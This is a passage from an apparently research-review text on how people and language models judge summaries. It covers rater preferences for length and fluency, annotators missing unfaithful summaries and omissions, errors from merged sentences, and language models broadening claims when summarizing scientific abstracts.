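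We should also expect a middle category to rank near the middle. A summary with one unsupported fact should lose to a summary with none and beat a summary with several, so its wins and losses partly cancel. Medium length ranked in the middle too.

GPT-4's mistakes blur this category further. In manual checks, GPT-4 split 43 of 50 summaries into facts correctly and was 89% accurate at detecting unsupported facts. If that accuracy applies to each fact separately and the mistakes are independent, about 44% of summaries with five facts would have at least one wrong label. Many summaries labeled as having one unsupported fact may have had none. GPT-4 is much less likely to have found several unsupported facts by mistake, so the low strength of that factor is more reliable.

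#### Does every feature of the winner deserve credit?

The method also assumes that every factor of the preferred summary beats every factor of the rejected one, apart from those they share. Hu and colleagues give an example with two summaries of a post. Summary A is of medium length and has two unsupported facts. Summary B is longer, reuses more of the post and has one unsupported fact. A has seven factors that B doesn't share, and B has eight that A doesn't share. If a labeler prefers B, the method records 56 wins from that choice. One of these is a win for "one unsupported fact" over "medium length", even if the labeler chose B for its extra detail and never noticed the error.

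Hu and colleagues call this a strong assumption. To test the model, they added meaningless random factors, and none ranked among the most or least favoured. This suggests that noise alone is unlikely to produce an extreme rank, but a real factor could still rank high or low because of other factors that tend to occur with it. For example, short summaries usually covered little of the post, and fluent, clear summaries tended to have fewer unsupported facts. Some of the apparent preference for fluency may therefore be a preference for accuracy, or the other way round.

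Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-4's questions from the labeler instructions in Stiennon and colleagues' study, so "same purpose as the post" may rank first partly because labelers were following those instructions. The method also gives every choice equal weight, although in 26% of the pairs the labeler thought the winner was only "possibly" better.

In 1,254 pairs of summaries of CNN/DailyMail news articles, by contrast, the strongest factor was being among the longest quarter of summaries, and reusing much of the article came fourth. Fluency was not in the top ten, and "no unsupported facts" was barely in it. These raters apparently wanted fuller summaries, much like the raters in RoSE. But the coverage measure counts reused wording regardless of its importance, so a summary could score well and still omit a crucial qualification.

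### Do people like new wording?

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, avoided sharing out the credit for a win. They took each factor separately and asked how often the preferred summary had more of it. With ties removed, the score is

(pairs where the preferred summary had more − pairs where it had less) ÷ all pairs

A score of 0.2 means the preferred summary had more of the factor in 60% of pairs, and −0.2 means 40%. The human choices again came from OpenAI's Reddit data, so this analysis is not an independent replication.

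Oh and colleagues compared people with language models on two tasks. The models chose between existing summaries, and they also wrote five summaries of a post, intended to merit scores from 1 to 5. The writing task shows what a model adds when it writes for a higher score.

| Factor | People | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-4o as writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same purpose as the post | 0.596 | 0.626 | 0.142 |
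| Number of facts | 0.328 | 0.362 | 0.844 |
| Share of the post's facts included | 0.274 | 0.339 | 0.779 |
| Length | 0.257 | 0.386 | 0.976 |
| Share of facts unsupported | −0.037 | −0.106 | 0.058 |
| Share of words not in the post | −0.167 | −0.213 | 0.508 |

People preferred the summary with fewer new words in about 58% of pairs, which is evidence against a general preference for rewording. If they had one, the score would be positive, as it is for GPT-4o's writing.

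Raters might avoid new words for other reasons. An invented fact usually introduces new words. New words can also be too formal for a Reddit post. In one example, raters preferred "gotten back together" to "renewed romantic connection". Hu and colleagues grouped summaries by their share of new words and found that the share made little difference.

A dislike of new words also doesn't help readers catch the errors in the corvadine summaries. The merged summary is wrong about who had the irregular heartbeat, yet nearly all its words come from the source.

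Oh and colleagues' score for unsupported facts is close to zero. People chose the summary with the larger share of them in about 48% of pairs, so accuracy on this measure barely predicted their choice. *DecipherPref*, by contrast, found a heavy penalty for summaries with many unsupported facts. Both results would make sense if people reject summaries with several errors but usually accept those with one, because Oh and colleagues' score counts a slight difference in accuracy the same as a large one.

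Something similar happens when people judge faithfulness itself. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models judge summaries sentence by sentence and compared the results with human labels for whole summaries. Under a strict standard, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but the human labels fitted the average of the sentence judgements better than this rule. A manual review also found genuine errors in a substantial fraction of the summaries that people had labelled faithful.

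GPT-4o penalized unsupported facts more than people did. But GPT-4o also labeled which facts were unsupported, so its judgements and the labels could share the same mistakes, which would make the judgements look better than they are.

#### When people choose the shorter summary

People preferred longer, more detailed summaries overall, but much less strongly than GPT-4o's writing favored them. Oh and colleagues also had people compare summaries that models had written to deserve different scores. In one post, an 18-year-old had asked his long-distance girlfriend for an open relationship. GPT-4o's high-scoring summary gave their ages, her angry reply and his question about whether he could keep the relationship. People preferred its low-scoring summary, which said only that he had asked for an open relationship, that she got mad and told him to go away, and that he wanted advice.

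His question about keeping the relationship is arguably the point of the post, so omitting it may matter. A rater who saw both summaries almost certainly noticed the difference in detail. But the researchers picked the example from cases where people disagreed with the model's scores, so it doesn't show how often people make such choices.

### Recent evidence from chatbot answers

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 address the same issues using answers to people's questions instead of summaries. In the largest, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 answers in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, length had the strongest association with the rating. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, with other features held constant. Refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings,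 as Hosking and colleagues had also found.

Chen and colleagues examined what made answers seem accurate, but did not check whether they were accurate. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of factual, informative answers at 89 out of 100 on average. They then perceived longer answers as more factual. Answers with more numbers and names per 100 words, a crude sign of specific information, seemed hardly more factual.

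Extra length by itself may not appeal to people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to make answers wordier, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or fuller of jargon, while trying to keep everything else the same. This comes closer to holding the prose fixed than any of the studies above. On average, the five features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12). People may prefer long answers in ordinary use because these usually contain more information, and like them less when the extra words add nothing.

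Even the direction of the length preference can depend on the method. Oh and colleagues found that people slightly preferred longer replies on a Reddit forum for academics (0.151). *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people generally liked concise, informal replies on the same forum, while GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal ones.

### What a low weight can mean

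An error that raters don't notice can't affect their scores, except by changing how the text reads. Roughly speaking, then:

average drop in score = chance of noticing the error × drop when noticed

In texts written without a style instruction, crowdworkers reported inconsistency about a third as often as Hosking and colleagues did. If raters notice one such error in three and deduct 0.9 points for each one they notice, scores drop by an average of 0.3 points per error. Raters who notice every error but deduct only 0.3 points for each would produce the same average. A regression on overall scores can't distinguish the two groups, although only the first needs help finding errors.

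Under the formula, the gap in weight between refusals and factual errors also looks less like a measure of what people value. Everyone notices a refusal, so its weight reflects almost entirely how much people dislike it. Factual errors weigh less partly because many people don't notice them.

The assertiveness experiment is the best evidence that noticing errors matters, since a change of tone made crowdworkers report far fewer of them. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues also found that people who ranked a quality high among their priorities tended to rate models higher if other participants had perceived those models as strong on it. But these people did not reliably favour answers that scored well on an automatic measure of that quality. People seem to reward the qualities they care about when they can perceive them, though the automatic measures may have been poor.

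For some omissions, it is more likely that raters noticed the problem and didn't mind it. A rater who sees the careful and unhedged corvadine summaries side by side can tell that one lacks the hedge without opening the source. To find the mistake in the merged summary, the rater has to check the source for which patients had the irregular heartbeat. If raters choose the unhedged summary, inattention is therefore a less likely explanation than it would be if they chose the merged one.

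Some ratings may not express a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of human feedback and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators shifted average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Their examples concern judgements of harm, not summaries, but the same problem could affect any average weight given to errors. A low average might combine some raters who punish every error they find with others whose answers would change if they rated the same text again.

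## Why do annotators miss faults when they have the source?

People miss errors in summaries even when they have the source and their only task is to look for errors. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) used GPT and Claude models to write three summaries of each of 32 amateur short stories from Reddit, which averaged 767 words. People then judged whether each of the 96 summaries was consistent with its story, meaning that it neither misrepresented the story's details nor added unsupported ones.

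Four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and four freelancers from Upwork judged each summary. A summary counted as faithful if at least three of the four raters in a group accepted it. The Mechanical Turk workers found 97% of the summaries faithful, and the Upwork freelancers found 64%. Subbiah and colleagues write that they found 45% faithful when they did the task themselves, but the counts in their tables come to 55%, so 45% is probably the share they found unfaithful.

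Everyone had the same stories and the same question, so the gap must come mostly from how carefully each person read, how well they followed the stories, or how willing they were to object. The authors also had the advantage of discussing their disagreements.

### Three checks of the same summaries

Subbiah and colleagues stopped using Mechanical Turk and compared three checks that were more thorough. In the first, three Upwork annotators marked every sentence as faithful or unfaithful and explained each objection. A summary failed if at least two of them objected to the same sentence. In the second, three of the paper's authors judged each summary as a whole, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a verdict, which took about ten hours in total. In the third, GPT-4 listed possible inconsistencies, and three other Upwork annotators responded to each one in writing before judging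 the summary.

The researchers then combined the results by accepting every rejection from the first two checks and reviewing those from the third. This gave them 60 unfaithful summaries out of 96. They called 20 of these easy, because they had failed all three checks, and the other 40 hard.

| Check | Unfaithful summaries found (of 60) | Share of the 40 hard ones | Found by no other check |
|---|---|---|---|
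| Upwork annotators, sentence by sentence | 35 | 38% | 2 |
| Authors, whole summary | 43 | 58% | 4 |
| Upwork workers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 75% | 6 |

The Mechanical Turk workers had rejected only three summaries, so they must have missed at least 57.

Each check found all the easy cases by definition, but the sentence annotators' votes divide the cases without relying on the other two checks. These annotators rejected 35 summaries. All three objected to the same sentence in 14 of them, and only two did in the other 21. The authors, who hadn't seen these votes, caught 13 of the 14 but only 11 of the 21. The workers with GPT-4's suggestions caught 13 of the 14 and 16 of the 21.

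Those workers also rejected 15 summaries that turned out to be faithful. In one case, an argument from GPT-4 persuaded them to object that a character was not the victim of a curse because it had fallen on her father, although she complains that it ruined her life too.

The errors that were hard to catch were often small. One summary says a man turns the heroine down and calls her a Karen, but in the story his husband calls her that. Only the workers with GPT-4's suggestions caught this mistake. Like the merged corvadine summary, it attaches a fact to the wrong person. Another summary describes a man who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day. The story supports that reading until he kills his date and eats her heart. The sentence annotators missed this error, though it is obvious once someone points it out.

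Newer models made fewer obvious errors. Based on the sentence annotators' votes, the three older models produced nine easy cases and six hard ones, while the three newer models produced five easy cases and fifteen hard ones. The newer models also summarized longer stories, averaging 849 words compared with 610, which may explain some of the change.

### Why agreement was a poor guide

The sentence annotators missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, even though they agreed with each other almost perfectly, with an agreement score of 0.85. Researchers often take a score that high as a sign that the labels are right.

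Agreement among annotators shows only that they gave the same answers. Suppose 100 sentences contain five obvious errors and five subtle ones, and three annotators all catch the obvious errors and pass everything else. They agree perfectly but miss half the errors, and adding a fourth annotator who reads the same way would not help.

The authors, by contrast, all gave the same first answer for only 46% of the summaries. With three people answering a yes-or-no question, that works out to two of them agreeing about 64% of the time on average, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The authors still found eight more unfaithful summaries than the sentence annotators did.

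Some of the difference in agreement comes from the size of the unit, since most single sentences are plainly fine and a whole summary gives raters more to disagree about. The two checks also handled disagreement differently. If only one sentence annotator spotted an error, the other two outvoted that person and the summary passed, whereas if only one author spotted it, the discussion gave the other two a reason to look again. An annotator may therefore have noticed some of the 25 errors but been outvoted.

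Even 60 is probably too low. The authors caught 24 of the 35 summaries that the sentence annotators had rejected, or 69%. If they caught the same share of all the unfaithful summaries, the 43 they found would imply a total of about 63. The true number is likely to be higher, because errors that one group has already found tend to be easier to find than average.

### Missed, forgiven or debatable?

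A mistaken "faithful" label doesn't always mean that the annotator overlooked something. Zhang and colleagues, who found that people's labels for whole summaries fit an average of the sentences, also looked for individual mistakes. They picked out summaries that people had labeled faithful although all five of their language models objected to the same sentence, and had an annotator check a sample of those sentences against the source. In three datasets, 37 of 51 were genuinely unfaithful. (Zhang and colleagues include a fourth dataset, HaluEval, but Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, list ChatGPT as its annotator.)

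The original annotators may have missed these sentences, or they may have noticed them and decided not to fail a good summary over one bad sentence. A single label per summary doesn't show which happened. The sentence annotators in *STORYSUMM* labeled each sentence separately, so they had less reason to be forgiving. When they passed a faulty sentence, that is better evidence that they didn't notice the fault.

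In other cases the rules are unclear. Ding and colleagues had two graduate students label 2,044 sentences from model summaries, and about 9% of a typical model's sentences were supported only for a reader with outside knowledge. One summary credits the golfer Jack Nicklaus with six wins at the Masters, while the article mentions only his six green jackets. A golf fan knows that the winner gets the jacket, but another annotator could reasonably call the claim unsupported. Annotators can similarly disagree about how certain a source is.

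Annotators also report errors that aren't there. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), 124 crowd workers marked errors in short hotel promotions written by a language model, with the hotel's description in front of them. When experts reviewed 60 of the marked passages, 32 contained no error. One of the attention checks was a claim that a hotel in Dubai had views of the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed the checks, even though the researchers had run three pilot studies and offered a bonus for passing.

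False alarms were more common with longer descriptions, so Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a detail as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the description. The Mechanical Turk workers may have had the same difficulty but accepted the summaries instead. If so, annotators who can't find the evidence may guess either way, possibly depending on how the task is worded. Schmidtová and colleagues asked people to mark errors, while Subbiah and colleagues asked whether the summary was consistent.

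### Does checking smaller pieces help?

Finding the relevant passage is the most time-consuming part of checking a summary, according to Ding and colleagues. Splitting a summary into small units makes the search easier because the annotator looks for one fact at a time. It also brings annotators' scores closer together. Krishna and colleagues saw the largest improvement on summaries of science fiction stories, where the standard deviation fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points on a 100-point scale.

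Two annotators who spot the same error can still score the whole summary 70 and 85 because they disagree about how much the error matters. Yes-or-no judgements don't require them to decide that. There are also many of them, so one annotator's stray mistakes partly cancel out in the average.

Krishna and colleagues tested how many units are necessary by keeping only a random half of each annotator's judgements. The ranking of the summaries changed little, correlating at 0.78 to 0.89 with the full ranking. But the standard deviation rose by 30–40%, close to the 41% expected from halving the number of independent judgements (√2 ≈ 1.41). This suggests that much of the improvement in agreement comes from averaging, and doesn't show that annotators who check small units notice more errors. The largest improvement also comes from a comparison between different annotators, because the whole-summary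 ratings of the stories came from an earlier project.

A second experiment measured accuracy directly. Krishna and colleagues changed 50 units in human-written summaries, for instance by swapping a name or adding a negation, and mixed them with 50 unchanged ones. Annotators judged 93% of the units correctly, far better than anyone did in *STORYSUMM*. But the planted errors were cruder than crediting a husband's insult to the wrong man, and the annotators knew exactly which words to check.

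The annotators took a median of 41 seconds per unit, and almost two minutes for each of the first five, while they were still getting to know the story. Highlighting possibly relevant sentences in the source sped up those first units but didn't improve accuracy. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a 24-word summary has two or three units. At that rate, a 230-word summary would have 19 to 29 units and take one annotator roughly 13 to 20 minutes. If the summary is good, most of that checking finds no faults. Ding and colleagues, for example, found unfaithful content in only about 6% of GPT-5's sentences.

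### What finding an omission requires

All these experiments concern false or unsupported statements. The question in *STORYSUMM* was about misstatements, so a summary could omit an important scene and pass if the rest was accurate. The results show that people miss distortions, but they don't directly measure how often people miss omissions.

There are reasons to expect omissions to be harder to find. An annotator who doubts the heartbeat claim in the merged corvadine summary can search the source for "heartbeat", find the sentence and see which patients it describes. Krishna and colleagues' annotators worked like this, searching for names and other keywords from the summary. The unhedged summary offers no word to search for. To find out that it lacks a hedge, the annotator has to:

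1. read the source closely enough to see that the difference may be due to chance;
2. decide that this matters;
3. remember it while reading the summary;
4. notice that nothing in the summary conveys it.

An annotator who slips at any of the four steps will miss the omission. If they got each step right 80% of the time, and the steps were independent, they would find only 41% of omissions (0.8⁴).

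The last step can be difficult even for someone who knows which fact to look for. In one example from *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023), a patient experienced "dizziness and light-headedness", but the summary mentions only lightheadedness. Two annotators judged that the summary did not include the fact, and a third judged that it partially did. Another patient's depression had highs and lows, but the summary mentions only "periods of low mood". One annotator accepted this and two called it partial.

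#### Doctors and language models

However, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors in the one experiment here that planted both. They caught each kind between a quarter and a third of the time. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes the experiment, a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four drafts contained either a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 doctors failed to address the problem, and 35% to 45% sent the draft unedited.

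The study used only four faulty drafts and 20 doctors, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Doctors also know in advance what a safe reply should contain, so they may not need to work out what matters from the source, as a crowd worker reading an unfamiliar article would. Still, the result shows that omissions are not necessarily harder to catch for people who know what to expect.

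The difference is clearer for language models. Fox and colleagues had models score clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Each faulty note had an otherwise identical correct version, so guessing would give the faulty note the lower score 50% of the time. Across eight judge setups, the models scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing.

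A model that first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct notes. The best of the ordinary scoring methods flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the correct ones. Without a list of facts, the judge has nothing specific to look for when one is missing.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, found a similar difference in language models that were given both versions of a text. Three models scored about 99.5% at finding lines inserted into poems, but between 30% and 74% at naming missing lines. Scores rose when the researchers marked each place where text was missing. They suspect that the models' attention mechanism has trouble with omissions because there is nothing there to attend to. People read differently, so this is only a parallel to human annotation.

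### Missing information and easy reading

Psychologists call insensitivity to missing information omission neglect, and have studied it mostly in consumer choices. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, gave 98 business students a description of a car that mentioned three good features. The students then divided 100% among a list of features according to how much each mattered to their evaluation. Some students' list had nine features, including the three from the description, while the others' had only those three. Both lists ended with "all other attributes".

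Students with the full list gave the three described features 34.7% of the weight. If those with the short list had allowed for everything it left out, they would have put about 65% under "all other attributes". They put 19% there and gave the three described features 80.8%. They also liked the car more, rating it 1.65 on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with 0.31. (The paper prints these two averages in the wrong order for its own description of the result.)

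A summary might influence raters in the same way. A rater who reads the unhedged corvadine summary may conclude that the trial was about the number of headache days, and then judge the summary by how clearly it reports that number. This is an inference from a quite different task. The students were judging a car and could not look up the missing features, whereas a rater can check the source for what is missing. Some students may also have assumed that a list would include everything important.

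In another experiment, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues found that people rated a car less favourably when they saw it beside a more fully described car (0.66) than when they saw it alone (1.29). If the same applies to summaries, side-by-side comparison should help raters notice an omission, but only if the other summary includes the missing detail.

Easy reading may make people less inclined to check. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", in colours that were either easy or harder to read. Students judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly but significantly more often than chance would predict, and the harder ones about as often as chance.

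Legible type differs from smooth prose, and the students had no atlas to consult, whereas raters have the source. Applying the result to summaries therefore assumes that smooth prose produces the same feeling of ease, and that raters rely on this feeling when deciding which sentences to check. Crowdworkers reported fewer errors in assertive texts, which is compatible with these assumptions, but assertive wording may also persuade people in other ways.

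Training can reverse people's tendency to judge easy-to-read statements as true. *Reversing the Truth Effect* describes an experiment that did this using statements that were more likely to be false when they were easy to read. Annotators who repeatedly find errors in polished summaries might similarly learn to distrust polish, provided that someone tells them about the errors they missed.

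## What goes wrong when facts from different sentences are merged?

A merged sentence can be false even when every phrase in it comes from the source, because the phrases may have described different people, events or times.

### How merging works and where it fails

To merge two sentences, a writer or a program has to:

1. choose two source sentences worth combining;
2. find what links them, such as a person or event that both mention;
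3. keep part of each and join the parts.

Language models don't carry these out as separate operations, but the steps help to locate their mistakes.

*Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization* (Lebanoff, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2020) calls the links "points of correspondence", which are pairs of phrases, one in each sentence, that mean the same or nearly the same thing. In one example, the cricketer Allan Donald appears by name in one sentence and as "the 48-year-old former Test paceman" in another. A summarizer that matches the two phrases can safely attach facts from either sentence to Donald.

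*The Power of Summary-Source Alignments* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between merging several accounts of the same thing and merging different facts. A summarizer may treat two facts as one when combining similar accounts, or invent the relation between facts when combining different ones.

Merging facts can put a country in the wrong role. A news story in the 2020 study reported that the International Criminal Court had opened an examination that might lead to war crimes investigations against Israelis, and that Israel and the United States had opposed the Palestinians' efforts to join the court. One model merged these facts into a claim that Israel and the United States "are investigating possible war crimes". In the model output that the researchers thought best, the two countries oppose the court's investigation. That is plausible, but the two source sentences mention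 only their opposition to Palestinian membership.

Merging can also change the order of events. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for fun shows to watch. The chatbot suggests one on Netflix, and the person replies that they only have Peacock. The summary merges the request with the reply, so that the person asks for shows on Peacock and the chatbot suggests Netflix ones, which makes the chatbot seem to have ignored the request.

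Invented causes can be harder to judge. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) includes a summary of an article about a zoo's panda cub. According to the article, the zoo was closed because of the pandemic, and the cub appeared only on a live stream for the same reason. In the summary, the cub appeared on the live stream because the zoo was closed. Dreyer and colleagues count this as correct, and it is probably true, but the article doesn't give the closure as the reason.

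In the source for another of their examples, Bob Barker returns to host part of the April 1 edition of a game show before handing over to Drew Carey, "who finished up". In the summary, Carey finishes up "the show's final episode". Like the merged corvadine summary, it uses mostly the source's words to describe something that isn't in the source.

### What annotators found in 2019

Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, had Mechanical Turk workers judge 600 merged sentences from summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Five systems that predate large language models produced 500 of the sentences, and the other 100 came from the reference summaries. About four workers judged each sentence. They saw the article with the two most likely source sentences highlighted.

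A program chose those two sentences by word overlap. It found the article sentence most similar to the summary sentence, removed the words they shared, and looked for the best match to what was left. If it found no second match, it classed the summary sentence as a shortened version of one article sentence, and the study excluded it.

The systems' merged sentences were grammatical 78.4% of the time but faithful only 61.7% of the time, compared with 91.6% and 88.4% for the reference sentences. The systems' averages count each system equally, although one supplied 171 sentences and another only 16. Weighting by the number of sentences lowers the systems' average faithfulness to about 57%.

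The results also depended on how the parts were joined:

| Method | Faithful | Grammatical | Content covered by the highlighted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced concatenation (pieces of similar length, joined end to end) | 82.6% | 86.9% | 94.4% |
| Unbalanced concatenation (a long piece joined to a short one) | 69.4% | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| Replacement (one description of a person or thing swapped for another) | 53.1% | 82.0% | 77.6% |
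| Other methods | 25.2% | 68.2% | 27.0% |

Sentences made by replacement were about as grammatical as those made by concatenation, yet nearly half were unfaithful, since replacement can put the wrong person into a sentence without making it ungrammatical.

The 25.2% for other methods is less reliable. The highlighted sentences covered only about a quarter of the content of these merges. The systems may have invented the rest, or the program may have highlighted the wrong sentences. Lebanoff and colleagues acknowledge that wrong highlights could have steered annotators away from better evidence. Agreement between annotators was also fairly low, which is why the researchers had several annotators judge each sentence.

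The study has no comparison group of unmerged sentences. It cites earlier work that found errors in 25% and 27% of the outputs of similar systems, whether merged or not, compared with 38% in its own sample. This suggests that merging was riskier than shortening, but different people judged each sample.

Rewording may also have caused some of the errors. Concatenation mostly copies the source, while the less faithful methods change more of it. Dreyer and colleagues varied the amount of rewording by having one model summarize the same articles with different rewards or penalties for copying. On CNN/DailyMail, annotators judged 95% of sentences accurate with the most copying and 77% with the most rewording.

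That experiment doesn't fully separate rewording from merging, however. For each copied run of *n* words, the penalty multiplies a summary's probability by

2^(−*n*² ÷ *h*²)

where a smaller *h* makes the penalty harsher. With *h* = 4, copying eight words in a row multiplies the probability by 1/16, but copying two separate runs of four multiplies it by only 1/4. The model can therefore avoid much of the penalty by stitching short pieces together, and some of those may come from different sentences.

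### Are raters suspicious of rewording?

In the 2020 follow-up, five Mechanical Turk workers compared each merged sentence with only its two source sentences and judged whether it was true to them and added no new meaning. The researchers used 200 pairs of sentences, each merged by three models and by the person who wrote the reference summary.

| Who merged the sentences | Judged truthful | Words found in the source | Three-word phrases found in the source |
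|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-Generator, an older model | 63.6% | 97.5% | 72.8% |
| Transformer | 71.7% | 91.9% | 54.2% |
| Transformer given the points of correspondence | 70.9% | 92.0% | 56.4% |
| Human | 67.2% | 72.0% | 20.9% |

The human merges departed furthest from the source's wording and came third, so raters don't seem to simply trust smooth rewording. Lebanoff and colleagues suggest that people sometimes perceive a merge as less truthful when it reuses less of the source. Raters who have the two source sentences in front of them may therefore be suspicious of rewording.

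Raters can't have looked only for copying, though, because Pointer-Generator copied the most and scored lowest. The human writers had also read the whole article, and their merges occasionally included facts from elsewhere in it, which a rater who saw only two sentences would correctly call new. In 2019, when raters could see the full article, they accepted 88.4% of the human merges. The two studies used different questions and samples, but the 21-point gap between them is much larger than the 4.5 points separating the human merges from the Transformer's in 2020. Some of what looks like suspicion of human merges is probably due to raters seeing only two sentences.

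People may be more lenient when they have to check a sentence against a long source. Zhang and colleagues found that labels for whole summaries behave like an average of the sentences, then repeated their analysis within single sentences. A language model split about 10,000 human-labeled sentences into roughly five smaller claims each, and five models checked every claim. The human labels again fitted the average better than the strict rule, for all five models on both datasets. Among sentences that people had labeled faithful, 13.9% in one dataset and 9.8% in the other contained a claim that all five models rejected.

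A manual check confirmed only some of those rejections, so the percentages are not error rates. The researchers also did not identify which sentences were merges. But a bad merge often has several correct facts and one wrong connection, so an annotator who averages over the whole sentence is likely to accept it.

Splitting the sentence into separate claims doesn't always expose the mistake. The person in the Peacock conversation wanted shows on Peacock, and the chatbot suggested one on Netflix. Someone checking each claim on its own could accept both without considering their order.

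### Merging in current models

Researchers now seldom count merged sentences separately, so there is no direct equivalent of the 2019 figures for current models. They usually sort errors by what is wrong with the result, so bad merges fall into several categories. *InFi-Check* (2026) places merged sentences under co-reference errors, in which a word or phrase refers to the wrong thing. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) treats some merging of separate events, or of different people's attributes, as a source of ambiguity, though it excludes simple misattributions.

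The closest recent match to this kind of merging is the error that Ramnath and colleagues call "wrong linking". Expert annotators checked 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, had written of conversations with a chatbot. They found at least one hallucination in 70% of the summaries, and most types occurred in roughly 15–30%. But wrong linking can also occur within a single phrase, as in one example where "roasted beets and potato salad" becomes "roasted potato and beet salad".

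Language models were poor at finding these errors. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 69% on wrong linking, where guessing would score 50%, and three other models scored between 53% and 58%. Using such models to count bad merges automatically would be unreliable.

Current models probably fail less often than the systems of 2019. Ding and colleagues found 6% of GPT-5's sentences unfaithful. If about a third of its sentences were merges, as in the CNN/DailyMail reference summaries, and every unfaithful sentence was a merge, about 19% of merges would be unfaithful, half the 2019 rate. This is a rough ceiling, since GPT-5 was summarizing different texts and may merge more or less often than people do.

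#### Several documents at once

Merging is harder when the facts come from different documents, because the sources may describe the same event differently or use similar wording for different events. Dreyer and colleagues compared models trained on single news stories with models trained on sets of stories about the same event. At the same level of rewording, annotators judged 84% of summary sentences accurate for single stories and 69% for sets. The models' training data differed too, so merging across documents may explain only part of the gap.

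Timing also causes problems. *Where did you get that?* (2025) examined summaries of disaster reports and their matched source sentences, and attributes most of the six contradictions in meaning it found to shifts in time.

Automatic scoring can wrongly penalize a correct merge. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) had language models summarize sets of documents as bullet points, then matched each point to a single reference fact. They reviewed more than 700 points by hand and found that most of those wrongly marked as hallucinations had merged two ideas. Their list of error types has no category for bad merges.

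Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, measured how accurately a system groups matching claims from different news articles before it writes a summary. When the system relied on similarity alone, only 71% of the pairs it grouped were equivalent, because claims such as "30 killed" and "47 killed" are worded so similarly. Checking that each claim implied the other raised the figure to 90%. These figures measure only the grouping step, not the share of false sentences in finished summaries.

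Guan also asked a language model to summarize sets of articles directly. It presented both sides of only 18% of the conflicts between sources, compared with 61% for Guan's system, and typically gave a single consensus value. That value may be faithful to one of the articles, but the reader cannot tell that another article gave a different one.

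## How often do summaries drop qualifications and broaden claims?

A summary that merges no details can still misreport a finding by dropping a hedge or extending the claim to people the researchers never studied. Language models often do both, but the measured rates run from a few percent to about 90%, depending on the model, the source and what counts as a change.

### Broader claims in summaries of research

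Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts behind them. Most of the summaries were of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were of full medical articles. The researchers looked for three kinds of shift:

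| Shift | Source | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a specific group to a general claim | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, those on aspirin had significantly more blood clots than those on enoxaparin | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations |
| From past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine | Coffee "does not significantly increase" early heartbeats |
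| From description to advice | The results support using the Mediterranean diet in patients who already have heart disease | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for them |

A text counted as generalized if it stated any of its results as a general claim, a present-tense claim or a recommendation. The generalized corvadine summary ("Patients who take 20 mg of corvadine a day have two fewer headache days") would count because its claim is general and in the present tense.

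Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained such a claim. The table gives the share of summaries that contained one, first when the researchers asked for a summary and then when they also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. They didn't try the second prompt on every model.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
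| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

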